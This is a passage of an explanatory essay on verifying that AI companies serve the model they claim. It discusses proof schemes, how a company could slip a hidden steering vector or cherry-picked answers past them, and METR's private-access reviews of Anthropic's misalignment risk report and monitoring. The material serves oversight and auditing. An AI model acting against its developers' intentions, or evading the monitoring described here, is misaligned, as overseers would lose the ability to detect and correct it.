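At those speeds, proving one answer in a hundred would add 70% to 95% to a company's computing bill. Proving one in a thousand would add less than 10%, but random proofs, like random tests, would mostly miss a limit on 0.03% of requests. Letting customers demand a proof of any answer they found suspicious would be better.

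*FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a version meant for commercial services, lists changes a company might hide, including a cheaper system prompt and a smaller reasoning budget. Customers can't detect these changes from the text alone if the company makes them rarely. If a company committed to an ordinary model and then added a steering vector for certain requests, it should be unable to prove that the steered answers came from the model it committed to.

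However, a proof doesn't show that the committed model is free of steering. A company could, in principle, commit to a system that already contains a detector and a steering vector. Every proof would then succeed, and outsiders couldn't see the vector because the method is designed to hide the model's structure.

A company might also generate several honest answers and send only the one it liked, unless the scheme fixed the random choices in advance. *FlashProve-Next* points out that reconstructing a valid run afterwards takes at least as much computation as an honest one. That removes the incentive for a company trying to save money, but one trying to control content might do it anyway.

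It also matters which run the proof covers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a standardised rerun of the model, and cautions that this isn't evidence of what the company originally ran to produce the customer's answer.

### What private access adds

An independent party would therefore have to inspect the committed model. Anthropic's work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, is the best recent example of what such access can reveal. METR was studying catastrophic risks, not hidden changes to customers' answers, but the public faces much the same problem of trust.

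Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They read the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

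People who saw examples missing from the public report came to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public report would probably have been too confident in the monitoring.

This was a fairly light review, based entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote. Jurkovic and colleagues had to trust that the document was accurate and complete, and the public has to trust their description of the examples it can't see. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

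Later engagements went further. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

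METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe the important ones, so readers know roughly what is missing.

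*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of a public summary that differed from the private one. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This matched the private report's central estimate of just below two, but left out the report's caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement, partly because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. Steering should be easier to audit, because a company's records could establish whether a steering vector acted on a particular request.

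An auditor with access like METR's could also run the same prompts with each intervention on and off, which would provide the baseline that customers lack. The public would still have to trust that the auditor had seen every intervention and that the company went on to serve the system that was audited. A FlashProve proof could help confirm that the system was the same, and Constantin lists this among the uses Anthropic has in mind.

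### Staff who report hidden changes

Employees might know about an intervention that the company kept from its auditors. An engineer with a copy of the relevant settings could confirm the intervention in minutes, while an outsider might not be able to confirm it even after sending 10,000 requests to the model. But an engineer who expects to be fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement has good reason to stay quiet.

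Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct or serious danger, so they may not protect an employee who reports a hidden limit on lawful answers. A company that wanted to be believed could promise not to punish staff who told an independent auditor about any intervention missing from its public list. The auditor could then check whether the intervention had reached customers, since an engineer might mistake an internal experiment for a deployed change. Staff can report only what they know about, so the auditor would still have to test for side effects that nobody at the company had noticed.
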